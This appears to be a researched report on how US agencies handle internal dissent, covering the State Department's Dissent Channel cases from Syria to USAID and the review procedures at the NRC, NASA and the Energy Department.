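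Both sides could cite what happened next. Shapiro had warned that Assad's removal would empower Islamist extremists, and the group that led the offensive, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, had once been al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. In March 2025 sectarian violence on the coast killed more than a thousand people, mainly civilians from Assad's Alawite minority. But the state did not collapse in the first year as Iraq's and Libya's had, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2025.

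We would need to know what Syria would have looked like after the strikes that Obama did not order, and how many people would have died along the way, to judge the memo by its results. Assad's fall eight years later therefore does not prove the signers right or wrong. The signers made the memo harder to judge by not specifying how many strikes it should take to change Assad's behavior, or how long to wait before giving up. If they had, even the 2017 and 2018 strikes might have told us more. A fairer test is whether the argument was sound given what people knew in June 2016. By that standard, the signers explained well why the existing policy was failing but gave weak reasons to think their own would succeed.

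### Was the system working?

Cassidy defended the dissenters' use of the channel more firmly than he defended their plan. In a *Foreign Policy* article that Dvorak and Dorman summarize, he argued that the memo was a sign that the system was working, not an insurrection. Diplomats are supposed to argue about policy, and the channel had carried their argument to the top of the department.

He was right about delivery, since the Secretary knew about the memo and discussed it with some of its signers within days. The rules would have allowed his staff to reply in writing months later. It is less clear that the channel deserves the credit, because Kerry met the signers five days after the story broke, while reporters were asking daily what he would do. Few earlier dissenters had been received so quickly.

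The case also exposed a limit in the channel's design. A dissent memo might reach only the Secretary, even when the decision belonged to the president, as it did on Syria. Kerry already agreed with much of the memo but had lost the argument. According to the official who spoke to Reuters, Kerry would decide whether Obama saw it.

Shapiro thought they should not have tried again. Officials had debated such strikes many times since 2011, he wrote, and he had spent months promoting similar ideas himself. In his view, Obama had rejected them because they made little sense, not because he hadn't heard them. The rules reserve the channel for views that have not had a full hearing, so on a strict reading Shapiro had a point. But the ceasefire was new, and its failure gave officials a reason to reconsider an old option.

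More harshly, he charged that the signers must have known the memo would leak and probably intended it to. He argued that diplomats may disagree in private, but that if generals campaigned publicly against the president's policy, people would call for some of them to be fired. He predicted that the leak would lead this president and later ones to shut the State Department out of decisions even more. A former senior official similarly told Reuters that such disclosures corrode "the trust between the president and those who serve him."

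Nobody has publicly established who leaked the memo or why. A person familiar with it told Reuters that its authors wanted to start an internal discussion and had not meant it to become public. Reuters also raised the possibility that the leaker was looking beyond Obama's presidency to Hillary Clinton, then the likely Democratic nominee, who had favored a tougher line on Syria. The leaker may not have signed the memo, and even if one of the 51 signers did leak it, that would not make the others part of a coordinated effort.

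Kopp blames the number of signatures more than anyone's motives. He argues that a memo with even 50 signatures is sure to leak, because people share the text online to collect them, and that publicity then turns advice for the Secretary into ammunition for partisans. The memo had 51 signatures, but the rules required only one. Three or four of the signers could have sent the same argument with a better chance of keeping it confidential, though Kerry would not have learned how many officials working on Syria had lost faith in the policy.

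## 2017 to 2026: the travel ban, Afghanistan, Gaza and USAID dissents

On January 27, 2017, a week after taking office, President Donald Trump signed an order suspending refugee admissions and barring citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. State Department employees began drafting a dissent message that weekend. The *New York Times* reported that employees passed the draft from Washington to Jakarta and then across Africa, adding names along the way, and that one version appeared on Facebook. About 1,000 people signed within days, roughly one in 25 of the department's Foreign Service and Civil Service employees. The previous record was 51 signers, for the Syria memo.

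In the five-page memo, which Gurman quoted in The Nation, the signers argued that closing the door to "over 200 million legitimate travelers" to stop a small number of dangerous ones would not make the country safer. They added that the order ran against American values of nondiscrimination and fair play.

The draft leaked almost at once. When a reporter asked about it on January 30, White House press secretary Sean Spicer replied that the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go." The signers did not formally submit the memo to the acting Secretary of State, Thomas Shannon, until the next day, so the White House had threatened them before he received it. A State Department supervisor who said the same thing would have broken the rule against discouraging use of the channel, but the department's manual does not apply to the president's spokesman. Eleven senators wrote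 to the new Secretary, Rex Tillerson, that the remark seemed "intended as a veiled threat."

Gurman feared that the administration would destroy dozens of careers, but Bethany Milton, the memo's main author, later told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her. She said she knew one person who she believed had suffered reprisal and who retired without a fight. Her knowledge of the 1,000 signers was limited, and the inspector general has no case to count when someone retires without complaining.

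The memo did not change the policy. Federal judges blocked the order within days, the administration rewrote it twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018. The courts considered whether the order was lawful, not the signers' main argument that it was unwise.

A much less publicized message that year had slightly more effect. Elzar Camper, a diplomatic security specialist, proposed giving his bureau a larger role in vetting visa applicants. Senior officials thanked him without engaging with his main concerns. His own bureau's leaders were more interested and used some of his recommendations as talking points with National Security Council staff. Camper had the advantage of proposing something an administration worried about visas might want anyway.

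### How a message becomes a petition

Employees who collect signatures on that scale have in practice given up confidentiality before the Secretary reads their dissent message. As Kopp argued about the Syria memo, a text shared to gather names is sure to leak, and with thousands of possible suspects the department has little chance of finding out who leaked it.

They gain some protection in return. An administration can easily sideline one political officer in a small embassy, but punishing 1,000 employees would disrupt the department's work and attract attention. But the memo also gives officials a list of names, so they can still punish a few signers individually later.

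A long list of signers shows how widely staff object, but not whether they are right. The most useful signers on the travel ban were probably consular officers, who interview visa applicants and know how the existing checks work. Kerry could question some of the Syria signers about their plan, but no Secretary can question 1,000 people.

The signers had a good reason to skip the usual arguments up the chain of command. The White House had issued the order with very little consultation, and it took effect immediately, so most of them could not have objected earlier. That justified using the channel, though it did not require so many signatures. By the time the memo reached Shannon, it was mainly a public petition, and it is fairer to judge it as one. It showed the country that many diplomats opposed the ban, but it had little chance of succeeding as confidential advice to the Secretary.

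### The inspector general's finding on Brian Hook

Brian Hook, the director of the Policy Planning Staff, was in charge of the channel during Trump's first year. According to POGO, the State Department's inspector general confirmed in November 2019 that Hook had removed a career employee from her job for political reasons. Hook denied wrongdoing. By mid-2020 the department had not publicly disciplined him, and he was leading its work on Iran.

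The finding concerned an assignment on Hook's staff, not a dissent message. It still matters for the channel because dissenters who report reprisal must also inform the director, who in 2017 was Hook. The rules provide no alternative for staff who do not trust the director.

Three months earlier the inspector general had reported that two political appointees running the bureau responsible for relations with the United Nations and similar bodies had harassed staff, called some of them "disloyal" or "traitors," and tried to make "conformance to the President's beliefs" a requirement for new positions. About 50 of the bureau's 300 US-based employees left in roughly a year, and nearly all the former employees whom investigators interviewed said poor leadership had contributed to their decision. One of the appointees left voluntarily. The other disputed many of the findings and stayed on after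 counseling from the department's leaders. Neither case involved the Dissent Channel, but both were relevant to an employee deciding whether to use it.

### The cable from Kabul

President Joe Biden's administration was more welcoming of dissent. His Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said he answered every dissent he received. The best-known dissent of his tenure, about Afghanistan, reached him in July 2021.

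Biden had announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan by August 31, 2021. On July 13, twenty-three Americans at the embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable warning that the Taliban were gaining ground fast and that the Afghan government could collapse soon after the troops left. The *Wall Street Journal* disclosed the cable on August 19, four days after Kabul fell.

The signers asked the department to begin evacuation flights by August 1, to start registering Afghans who qualified for special visas because they had worked for the United States, and to use tougher language about Taliban atrocities. These requests were easier to act on than the Syria signers' proposal, since none of them required Biden to reverse his decision to withdraw.

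Blinken told Congress that September that he had read the cable, responded to it and taken it into account. He said some of its proposals were already under way and the department had adopted others. The White House had announced an airlift for Afghan visa applicants on July 14, the day after the cable, too soon for the cable to have caused it. The first flight, carrying only about 200 people, reached the United States on July 30. Many thousands of eligible Afghans were still in Afghanistan when its government fell.

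Blinken also pointed out, correctly, that the cable had not predicted a collapse before the Americans left. That partly answers the charge that he ignored a precise forecast. But the signers advised preparing faster, and the case for doing so was even stronger given how little time was left. An embassy that expected trouble in September and began moving people in July would have been better prepared on August 15 than one that waited.

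The cable is probably the clearest recent case of the channel working as designed. Staff with direct knowledge sent practical advice, it reached the Secretary quickly, and he answered. Outsiders could not judge well whether he did enough about it unless they read the cable and the reply.

### Should Congress see dissent messages?

Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed both documents in March 2023. Blinken declined to hand them over, and the department offered a briefing and then short written summaries. McCaul did not think the department's own summaries were good enough evidence of its performance, and he prepared to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress. In May the department agreed to let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the documents with the signers' names removed. It later extended the offer to other members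 of the committee.

Blinken argued, as Kissinger had over Boyatt's memorandum in 1975, that employees would stop writing candidly if they thought Congress might read their messages. Some experienced diplomats share that worry. Nicholas Burns, the department's third-ranking official under President George W. Bush, told the Congressional Research Service that confidentiality was important. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, told POGO that on politically charged incidents "people won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out." A member of Congress who quotes a dissent at a hearing also makes the dissenter look like an ally of the opposition, even if that was not the dissenter's intent.

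McCaul had the stronger argument about this particular cable. He had said he would accept it without the names, so the department could give him the text and still protect the signers. By then the evacuation was over, and the committee was investigating deaths and decisions that mattered to many people besides the signers.

There is little evidence on whether access discourages dissent. Use of the channel peaked in 1977, two years after the fight over Boyatt's memorandum, and after the Syria memo leaked, 1,000 people still signed the next famous one. But people who sign a mass memo may not mind publicity. Freeman worried about officers who would write something frank and unpopular only if it stayed private, and nobody knows how many of them decide not to write.

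Congressional access could protect dissenters in some ways. A department that expects outsiders to read its replies has a reason to write better ones, and a committee that knows about a message can ask what happened to its author. The 2023 settlement kept most of this benefit with a modest loss of confidentiality, because members read the text under supervision and did not learn the names. However, the settlement came only after a contempt threat, and it set no rule for the next request.

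A diplomat who goes directly to Congress takes a bigger risk. Federal employees have a right to petition Congress under the First Amendment and a 1912 law, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that their legal remedies against retaliation are unclear if what they tell Congress is not whistleblowing. The State Department's rules on public communications, revised in September 2026, preserve the right to tell Congress about lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste or danger, but that list does not include disagreement with a lawful policy.

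### The Gaza dissents and the resignations

Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people, and Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza. Biden strongly supported Israel and sped up weapons deliveries. By mid-November, State Department employees had sent at least three dissent messages, according to the *New York Times*.

*Axios* described a memo that 100 State Department and USAID employees had signed. They accused Israel of war crimes and Biden of spreading misinformation, and wanted the government to push for a ceasefire. *Politico* obtained another, in which two midlevel officials argued that Washington should criticize Israel in public as it did in private, because its silence made the United States look like a dishonest broker in the region. *Politico* could not establish how many others had signed that memo or whether the two officials had submitted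 it. If few people signed it, its leak is evidence that a short list of names does not guarantee secrecy, although Kopp's criticism of mass signing might suggest that it does.

Blinken wrote to all staff that month, acknowledging the disagreement and saying that the department had held discussions with employees and that their feedback was informing policy. Some of his public language changed. On November 10 he said that "far too many" Palestinians had been killed. It would be hard to show that the dissents caused this, since allied governments, members of Congress and large numbers of protesters were pressing for the same change. Weapons deliveries, which many dissenters cared about most, continued, although Biden held back one shipment of large bombs in May 2024.

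Several officials decided that arguing internally was useless. Josh Paul, who had worked on arms transfers for more than 11 years, resigned in October 2023. He wrote that earlier sales to governments with poor human rights records had at least prompted a real debate inside the department, but the transfers to Israel had not. Annelle Sheline, who worked on human rights in the Middle East, left in March 2024. She had objected in dissent cables and at staff meetings, and told the *Washington Post* that doing so was pointless while the United States kept sending weapons to Israel.

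Elizabeth Shackelford, who called the channel a "shredder," had reached a similar conclusion years earlier. She resigned from the Foreign Service in 2017 and wrote a book, *The Dissent Channel*, about her time in South Sudan, where she thought the United States was protecting a government that was killing its own people.

The word is unfair to the channel under Blinken, if he read the messages as he said he did, but it does describe how the process can feel to an author who receives a polite restatement of the policy. Former employees told POGO in 2017 that replies often did little more than that. Even a reply that answers every point can leave the policy unchanged. On Gaza, the president had already heard the main arguments and made up his mind, so no improvement in the channel's procedure would have given Sheline what she wanted.

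An independent reviewer, rather than the Secretary, could have examined part of the dispute. American law restricts arms transfers to military units that commit gross violations of human rights and to countries that block American humanitarian aid. Stacy Gilbert, an official with about 20 years' experience in humanitarian work, resigned in May 2024 over a report in which the administration told Congress it did not assess that Israel was restricting aid at that time. She said the experts knew this was wrong. Whether trucks were being blocked is largely a question of fact, like the scheduler's false waiting times. The Dissent Channel sends a claim like hers to the same leaders who approved the report.

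### The message against dismantling USAID

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and froze almost all foreign aid, and his administration began dismantling USAID. That March, ten Foreign Service officers from USAID and the State Department sent a dissent cable against the dismantling. They opposed ending aid programs and what they regarded as improper layoffs, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026). They argued that the cuts would endanger American personnel and national security, weaken the country's economic and diplomatic position, worsen humanitarian crises and violate employees' legal protections.

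Reuters reported the same month that more than 700 people had signed a cable to Secretary of State Marco Rubio opposing the dismantling. This was probably the same message, organized by the ten, but that is not clear from the public accounts.

The cable combined a policy dissent about whether aid serves American interests, which is a matter of judgment, with complaints that the layoffs broke the law, which are for courts and the bodies that hear employment claims to decide. The channel normally excludes complaints like these, but they plainly bore on foreign policy because the administration ended the programs by dismissing the staff.

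The administration went ahead and cancelled most of USAID's programs, and the State Department took over the rest on July 1, 2025. Rubio explained that the government was "prioritizing trade over aid, opportunity over dependency, and investment over assistance," as a reader quoted him in The Foreign Service Journal's *Diplomacy in Danger* (2026). The change also removed a source of potential dissent, because USAID's staff had been the largest group outside the State Department that could use the channel.

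In October 2025, AFSA gave the ten its William R. Rivkin Award for constructive dissent by mid-level officers. The award profile in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with starting discussions within the government and prompting congressional inquiries, but gives no examples. AFSA was also suing the administration over the dismantling, and Congress had many other reasons to ask about the agency's closure. Eric Burkett, one of the winners, said he was proud to have taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been."

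Another winner, Andrea Capellán, said that Rubio had publicly denied that the cable existed. If she is right, the denial was worse for the channel than an unfavorable reply. Officials can keep a message confidential by declining to discuss it. If the Secretary instead denies that the message exists, its author cannot show that she used the official route unless she breaks the secrecy rule.

The award also provides some evidence against the worst fears about reprisal. The ten allowed the *Journal* to publish their names, and eight appeared at the ceremony. Burkett, a State Department officer, had a new posting lined up in Brazil. The USAID officers' cases are less useful as evidence, since the administration was eliminating their agency whether or not they objected.

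### The channel in late 2026

The Dissent Channel still formally exists, and the State Department still promises embassy staff in its manual that they won't be penalized for using it. The USAID cable appears to be the most recent dissent message with publicly known authors. The department doesn't publish the number of messages it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether employees are sending more than before or have nearly stopped.

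The conditions around the channel have changed much more. In July 2025 the department laid off more than 200 members of the Foreign Service and over 1,000 civil servants in one day, according to AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025). The administration also took away AFSA's right to bargain for diplomats (Kelemen, *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts*, 2025). At the end of the year it recalled about 30 career ambassadors, who had 90 days to find another assignment or retire.

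AFSA estimates that the Senior Foreign Service, the top ranks of career diplomats, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. This matters because the more successful dissenters of earlier decades usually had a senior ally, as the junior officers at the UN mission did in Donald McHenry. Only six of the 70 people the administration nominated as ambassadors in 2025 were career diplomats. The ambassadors in the best-documented reprisal cases were all political appointees, though a political appointee may handle dissent well.

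Rubio defended the reorganization in April 2025 by calling the department "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission." The administration also described the recall of ambassadors as routine. AFSA's president, John Dinkelman, disputed this because new presidents do not normally remove so many career ambassadors a year into a term.

The department's "fidelity" criterion for promotion can also be reasonably interpreted as a duty to carry out policy, as diplomats have always had to do even with policies they dislike. Under this interpretation, fidelity need not conflict with dissent, because an officer can argue against a decision in a dissent message and still defend it to a foreign minister. But officers must guess how evaluators will interpret the criterion, and cautious officers will assume that dissent counts against them.

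News reports in October 2026 made that guess more likely. They alleged that officials had asked diplomats up for promotion how they voted in the last three presidential elections, and had made clear that only Trump voters were eligible. The State Department denied this. The Steady State, a group of more than 450 former national security officials, asked the department's acting inspector general to find out whether it happened (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The Democracy Defenders Fund argues in *DDF Demands Investigation Into Reported Political Loyalty Test at State Department* (2026) that such questions could violate the Foreign Service Act and the Hatch Act, which limits political activity in government. The allegation remains unproven, but an inspector general is well equipped to settle it, unlike most disputes over policy.

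Surveys suggest that many diplomats are afraid to speak. According to AFSA's *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*, nearly a third of respondents to its 2025 survey had reconsidered their career plans that year, and fear of retaliation was among the reasons. In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some diplomats said that embassy reports now have to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news goes unreported. Others worried that political appointees were checking on them online or that the department might use AI to search their emails. The complaint about reporting closely resembles what Hydle described in Saigon. It concerns ordinary cables, which the department relies on far more than it relies on dissent messages.

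These surveys have limits. AFSA is in open conflict with the administration, and its members chose whether to respond. The 2025 survey had more than 2,100 responses and the 2026 one had 1,061, so the two groups may differ. Fewer people may have answered because the Service had shrunk or because they were afraid to, and the totals don't show which. The accounts of altered reporting come from "some respondents," and the report's summary gives no count. AFSA also found that 64 percent would choose the Foreign Service again, which suggests that despair is not universal.

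A separate survey of the whole federal workforce similarly found that only one in four employees believed they could report wrongdoing without retribution (Moynihan, 2026, *Federal employees are not ok*). The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran the survey after the government cancelled its own for 2025. The question was about whistleblowing, but employees who doubt that the legal protection for whistleblowers works are unlikely to rely on the weaker promise made to dissenters.

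Dinkelman says in The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026) that dissent "is not welcome and can lead to retribution." He leads an organization that the administration has tried to weaken, and he offered no count of cases. But if enough employees believe him, a channel that depends on the Secretary's goodwill can fail even if its rules stay the same. Democrats gained a new majority in Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted in AFSA's *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), wants them to protect diplomats from political retaliation. The new majority could also ask to read dissent messages, as McCaul did.

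## 1980 to 2026: technical agencies that rule on dissent

Unlike the State Department, several technical agencies require officials to rule on whether a dissenter is right. The best documented of their procedures is the Differing Professional Opinion at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants.

Most of the agencies set up their procedures after a disaster. POGO dates the NRC's procedure to 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. NASA began a confidential system for reporting hazards after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and added a broader dissent procedure after it lost Columbia in 2003. The Energy Department adopted its procedure in 2005, after reviewing investigations of Columbia and of a near miss at a commercial nuclear plant.

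Both shuttle accidents followed disagreements about engineering judgment. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Their managers overruled them, and the senior officials who approved the launch never learned of the objection. A channel like the State Department's might have helped by carrying the warning to those officials. It would probably have done less for Columbia, because the engineers in that case needed someone to examine whether they were right. They wanted pictures of the shuttle's wing, which a piece of foam had hit during launch, and the manager in charge of the mission knew about the request and cancelled it.

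### From the form to the ruling

An NRC engineer might think that the agency was wrong to let a power plant test its backup pumps less often. Under the rules the NRC approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023), she should first argue the point informally with her supervisor or the managers responsible for the decision. If that fails, she can submit a Differing Professional Opinion.

An employee can challenge any established position on a technical, legal or policy question that bears on the agency's mission. That includes administrative matters, most of which the State Department excludes from its channel. She cannot use the procedure to report fraud or misconduct, which go to the inspector general. She can reopen a question the agency has already considered only if she has significant new information.

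The form requires more of her than a dissent message would. She must identify the agency's position and where it appears, explain how her own differs, propose alternatives and describe what could happen if the agency rejects them. She also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low. Her supervisor must give her work time to do this.

An employee who wants to hide her identity can give an unsigned form to a manager or to the official who runs the program. That person can agree to act as her surrogate and relay questions and answers between her and everyone else. POGO found no other resolution mechanism with this option. A Freedom of Information Act request could still reach the records, and colleagues in a small specialty may guess who wrote the argument. The program does not accept fully anonymous submissions.

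The program manager screens the form and may try to settle the matter quickly by bringing the engineer together with the official who will decide the case. If they can't agree, a panel of normally three members reviews the case, with one member chosen from a list the engineer may supply. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office. No member should have authority over the engineer, and people who helped form the disputed position should stay off the panel if possible.

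The panel meets the engineer, writes a short summary of the issues, and sends it to her for comment and agreement. The review then stays within that summary, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one she asked. But if she finds another problem during the review, she may have to start a new case.

The panel can search records, interview staff and consult outside experts. It is not supposed to consider the engineer's qualifications or motives. Its report must give enough detail for an independent reader to understand its conclusions, and the engineer should receive a copy.

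The report does not bind the official who decides the case, normally the director or deputy director of the office that issued the disputed position. The procedure's main weakness is that independent people investigate the engineer's claim, but the head of the office she is criticizing rules on it. The director does have to explain the decision in writing, and the engineer can compare that explanation with the panel's findings, so a director who ignores a strong report leaves evidence for an appeal.

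She has 15 working days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's senior career official, or to the commissioners if her case arose in an office that reports to them. The appeal should focus on technical flaws in the decision. Whoever hears the appeal can rule without a second panel, and that ruling is final. Contractors can submit an opinion but cannot appeal.

Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to decide a case within 135 working days and an appeal within 77 more, a total of about ten months. The disputed position stays in force in the meantime unless a senior official intervenes, for example because the public is in immediate danger. The engineer must carry out the final decision even if she still disagrees.

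If the director orders changes, someone has to set completion dates and report on progress. The engineer can ask the NRC to publish the case file, with or without her name, though managers decide what to release. If staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a differing opinion, they must enclose the case file, so the commissioners receive the objection even if no supervisor mentions it.

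### Objecting before the decision

In 2006 the NRC added the Non-Concurrence Process. According to an NRC poster, employees use it to disagree with a draft that staff are still reviewing, and file a Differing Professional Opinion to challenge an established position. If the engineer had helped review the draft decision on the backup pumps, she could have refused to concur and put her reasons in writing.

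Only employees who had a role in creating or reviewing the document can object this way, according to POGO. A senior manager usually handles the objection. The employee gets at least one meeting, helps write an agreed statement of the issues and can ask for a written evaluation. There is no independent panel, and an employee can appeal only a decision about whether the objection was eligible. But an employee who loses can raise the same concern as a Differing Professional Opinion once the document is issued.

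One aim of the NRC directive on non-concurrence is early discussion. When an employee objects early, managers can correct a draft before anyone outside relies on it, and without admitting that the agency issued a bad decision. But only employees who were involved in the decision can use this process. Someone in another office who learns about the decision from the published version has only the slower procedure.

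From 2010 to 2018, NRC staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three Differing Professional Opinions a year. The agency had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees in those years, so this was roughly one formal objection a year for every 200 people. The State Department's long-run average is about one a year for every 2,800. This comparison overstates the difference, because many non-concurrences concern the kind of drafting dispute that diplomats settle when they clear a document. But Differing Professional Opinions alone came to about one a year for every 1,100 employees, still more than twice the State Department's rate.

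### Years of complaints about delay

Most Differing Professional Opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120. By 2023 the NRC had lengthened the target to 135 working days.

The people who submitted opinions seem to have minded the delay less than managers did. In a 2013 survey, 89 percent of the submitters who answered thought their panel had done a timely review. POGO does not say how many answered, and 89 percent could mean as few as eight out of nine people. In another survey in 2018, most dissenters who answered cared more about how effective the two procedures were than how efficient they were.

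The NRC has examined its own procedure repeatedly. Its notice of a 2004 revision cites an inspector general's audit from 2000 and a special review panel that finished in 2002. The agency assessed the program again in 2014. Its *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* began in March 2018 and produced 20 recommendations, many of them meant to settle disputes earlier and reduce the burden on managers. One would have let the deciding official skip the panel whenever "a more extensive review is not required." The more cautious 2023 rules allow a smaller panel, but they mention doing without one only when the official completely agrees with the dissenter.

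The Dissent Channel has no comparable series of public reviews. Much of the bad news about the NRC's procedure is public only because the agency asked its staff about it and published the answers.

### The test fuel dispute

A disagreement over experimental reactor fuel shows how an appeal can matter. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, manufacturers began developing fuel that should withstand a loss of cooling for longer. To test a new fuel, a power plant loads a few bundles of it, called lead test assemblies, alongside its ordinary fuel. The NRC had to decide how much to review before a plant loaded them.

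NRC staff set out preliminary positions in a letter on June 29, 2017. Lyman (2018), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the industry, said in a presentation that the letter generally supported the industry's approach. Companies wanted blanket authorization for all their trials of the new fuel, without NRC review and approval. Some staff members with significant licensing experience called the letter a questionable departure from past practice.

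One of them submitted a Differing Professional Opinion. The appeal decision is a memorandum to Michael Markley, the head of a plant licensing branch, so he was apparently the one who submitted it. Part of his case concerned facts a panel could check, such as how the NRC had treated earlier test assemblies. Other questions called for judgment, including how much risk a few new fuel bundles add to a reactor and how much review that risk justifies.

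In 2018 the agency drafted another letter to clarify its position and invited public comment. Harold Chernoff filed a non-concurrence on the draft. Regez, a member of the public, endorsed Chernoff's views in *Comment on FR Doc# 2018-14121*, attached the non-concurrence package and objected to "unreviewed and unapproved fuel experiments in our backyards." An outsider could thus use an employee's dissent while the policy was still a draft, which would have required a leak at the State Department.

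The official who first decided Markley's case rejected his opinion, and Markley appealed. The appeal decision came on March 14, 2019, more than 20 months after the original letter. It praised his "critical thinking" and said that the agency had made or would make "several important changes" to its processes. POGO reports that the NRC clarified its policies and processes as a result.

This is better evidence of influence than exists for almost any State Department dissent, because the agency credited the dissenter in writing. It doesn't show that he won the whole argument, since the changes POGO describes were to procedures, and POGO does not say that the NRC withdrew its position on the test fuel. Chernoff's objection and the public comments may also have had an effect. Still, the agency had already turned Markley down once, and without an appeal the case would have ended there.

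### Perceived and proven reprisal

POGO cites a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had submitted a Differing Professional Opinion reported negative consequences. They described changes to their duties and exclusion from meetings or career development opportunities. In a 2013 survey, 75 percent of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had led to a worse performance rating.

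POGO says only that few people responded to each survey, without giving numbers. With about three submissions a year, the 2016 figure could easily rest on a dozen people or fewer. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. The surveys recorded respondents' beliefs about what had happened to them and why, not confirmed findings. A manager might have reassigned someone for an unrelated reason or given a poor rating that the employee deserved.

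But a lack of proven cases would not show that the respondents were wrong. Someone who stops receiving invitations to meetings has little evidence to give an investigator. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who submitted three differing opinions, wrote in 2017 that managers had kept him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. After one refusal to let him travel, he reported possible retaliation to the inspector general, who by his account declined to investigate. He retired the next year, with his complaint neither confirmed nor ruled out.

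Larger surveys found that many other NRC employees also doubted they could dissent safely. In one survey, from 2014 or earlier, 36 percent of employees believed that submitting a differing opinion did not hurt a career, 18 percent believed that it did and 46 percent were unsure. In 2015, a fifth of respondents to an agency-wide survey did not think they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. No other agency POGO studied had published similar figures, so it is unclear whether the NRC was better or worse than the rest.

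Some managers evidently disliked the procedure. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, submitted a differing opinion himself. In a 2017 memorandum he complained that senior executives had called such opinions "nuclear bombs" and said that managers who submitted them lost the trust of their staff. A junior engineer who heard the same remarks would have had more reason to keep quiet than a senior manager like Pruett. A 2013 study that the NRC commissioned concluded that leaders' commitment was arguably the most important factor in whether such a procedure works.

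Going outside the agency could be riskier. Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer, believed the NRC was ignoring a report on what would happen to a reactor if a dam upstream failed. In 2012 he sent an unclassified report to several congressional offices and copied his superiors. His superiors asked the inspector general to investigate, and the inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutor declined the case, and Criscione still worked at the NRC in 2020. He was not using the dissent procedure, but his colleagues could see that the office meant to investigate reprisal had referred a critic for prosecution.

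In 2018 an NRC study found that the agency's ways of handling alleged retaliation over dissent "have been ad hoc." It also noted that the inspector general might pass a complaint back to the managers it concerned. A working group recommended neutral fact-finding, and by 2023 the agency had a separate procedure for allegations of retaliation over safety concerns. The personnel office runs that procedure and may not be neutral if it helped managers with the disputed personnel action.

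The 2023 rules also ask the inspector general to make reasonable efforts to supply figures on how many allegations employees submit, how many lead to investigations and how many prove true. Publishing these figures would help distinguish how often reprisal happens at the NRC from how much employees fear it, though the figures would leave out employees who never complained.

### NASA: proceeding at the manager's own risk

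NASA's procedure depends more on managers than on panels. Employees can use it for any substantive disagreement with a decision they think is "not in the best interests of NASA," even before the decision is final.

The two sides first write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, the likely effects, and what each side recommends. Engineers who disagree about a worn valve, for example, might agree on its measurements and test results but not on how long it will last. The manager who receives the document can then see which parts of the dispute concern facts and which concern judgment. In an emergency, the manager can let both sides argue their case orally instead.

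A dissenter who loses can appeal to the next level of management, and so on up to the NASA Administrator. At least two dissents had reached the Administrator by 2020, according to Nigel Packham, who managed the flight safety office at Johnson Space Center. He helped with two cases that took four to seven months, partly because the people involved worked at different NASA centers.

The disputed decision usually waits while the dissent is open. A manager can go ahead anyway, but must acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. This rule keeps a weak objection from stopping a launch and makes it harder for the manager to claim later not to have understood the danger. At the NRC, by contrast, an engineer files a Differing Professional Opinion after the decision, and filing it does not suspend the decision.

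It is hard to judge whether NASA's procedure works in practice. The agency tries to settle disputes at the lowest possible level and does not collect them centrally, so it cannot easily say how many there are or how they end. It prohibits retaliation, but its policy does not specify penalties. It has surveyed employees about the procedure and tried to simplify it in response. Peter Spidaliere, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, doubted that procedure could do much in "a culture that doesn't see the value of dissent." Goddard had its own way of handling dissent decades before 2003. NASA's Engineering and Technology Directorate gives its highest award, which includes money, to people who dissent to protect the integrity of engineering.

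Employees and contractors who are afraid to argue openly can report a safety hazard through NASA's 1987 reporting system. They mail a report to an outside contractor, who removes identifying details before passing it to NASA's safety officials. Investigators must not try to identify the author, and any who learn the author's identity by accident must leave the case. People had used the system at least 808 times by 2020, an average of almost 25 times a year. It is better suited to reporting hazards than to settling disagreements, because an anonymous author cannot help draft a joint statement or answer the other side. It can also be slow, since a case stays open until NASA has finished any repairs. In 2014 NASA said that less critical cases usually took nine to 18 months.

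### The Energy Department and the drug reviewers

The Energy Department based its procedure partly on the NRC's but limited it to technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. The department had about 14,000 employees in 2020, while more than 95,000 people worked for its contractors, which run the national laboratories. So unlike the NRC, it lets contractors' staff appeal to headquarters. They may need to, because the department can choose one of the contractor's senior managers to make the first decision.

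Its review panel can be a single person, but an official who wants to depart from the panel's recommendations must get approval from someone more senior, so the report carries more weight than an NRC panel's. The rules call for a decision within 80 days, but the department publishes no figures on use, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meets that deadline. Some contractors have a well-documented record of retaliating against employees who speak up.

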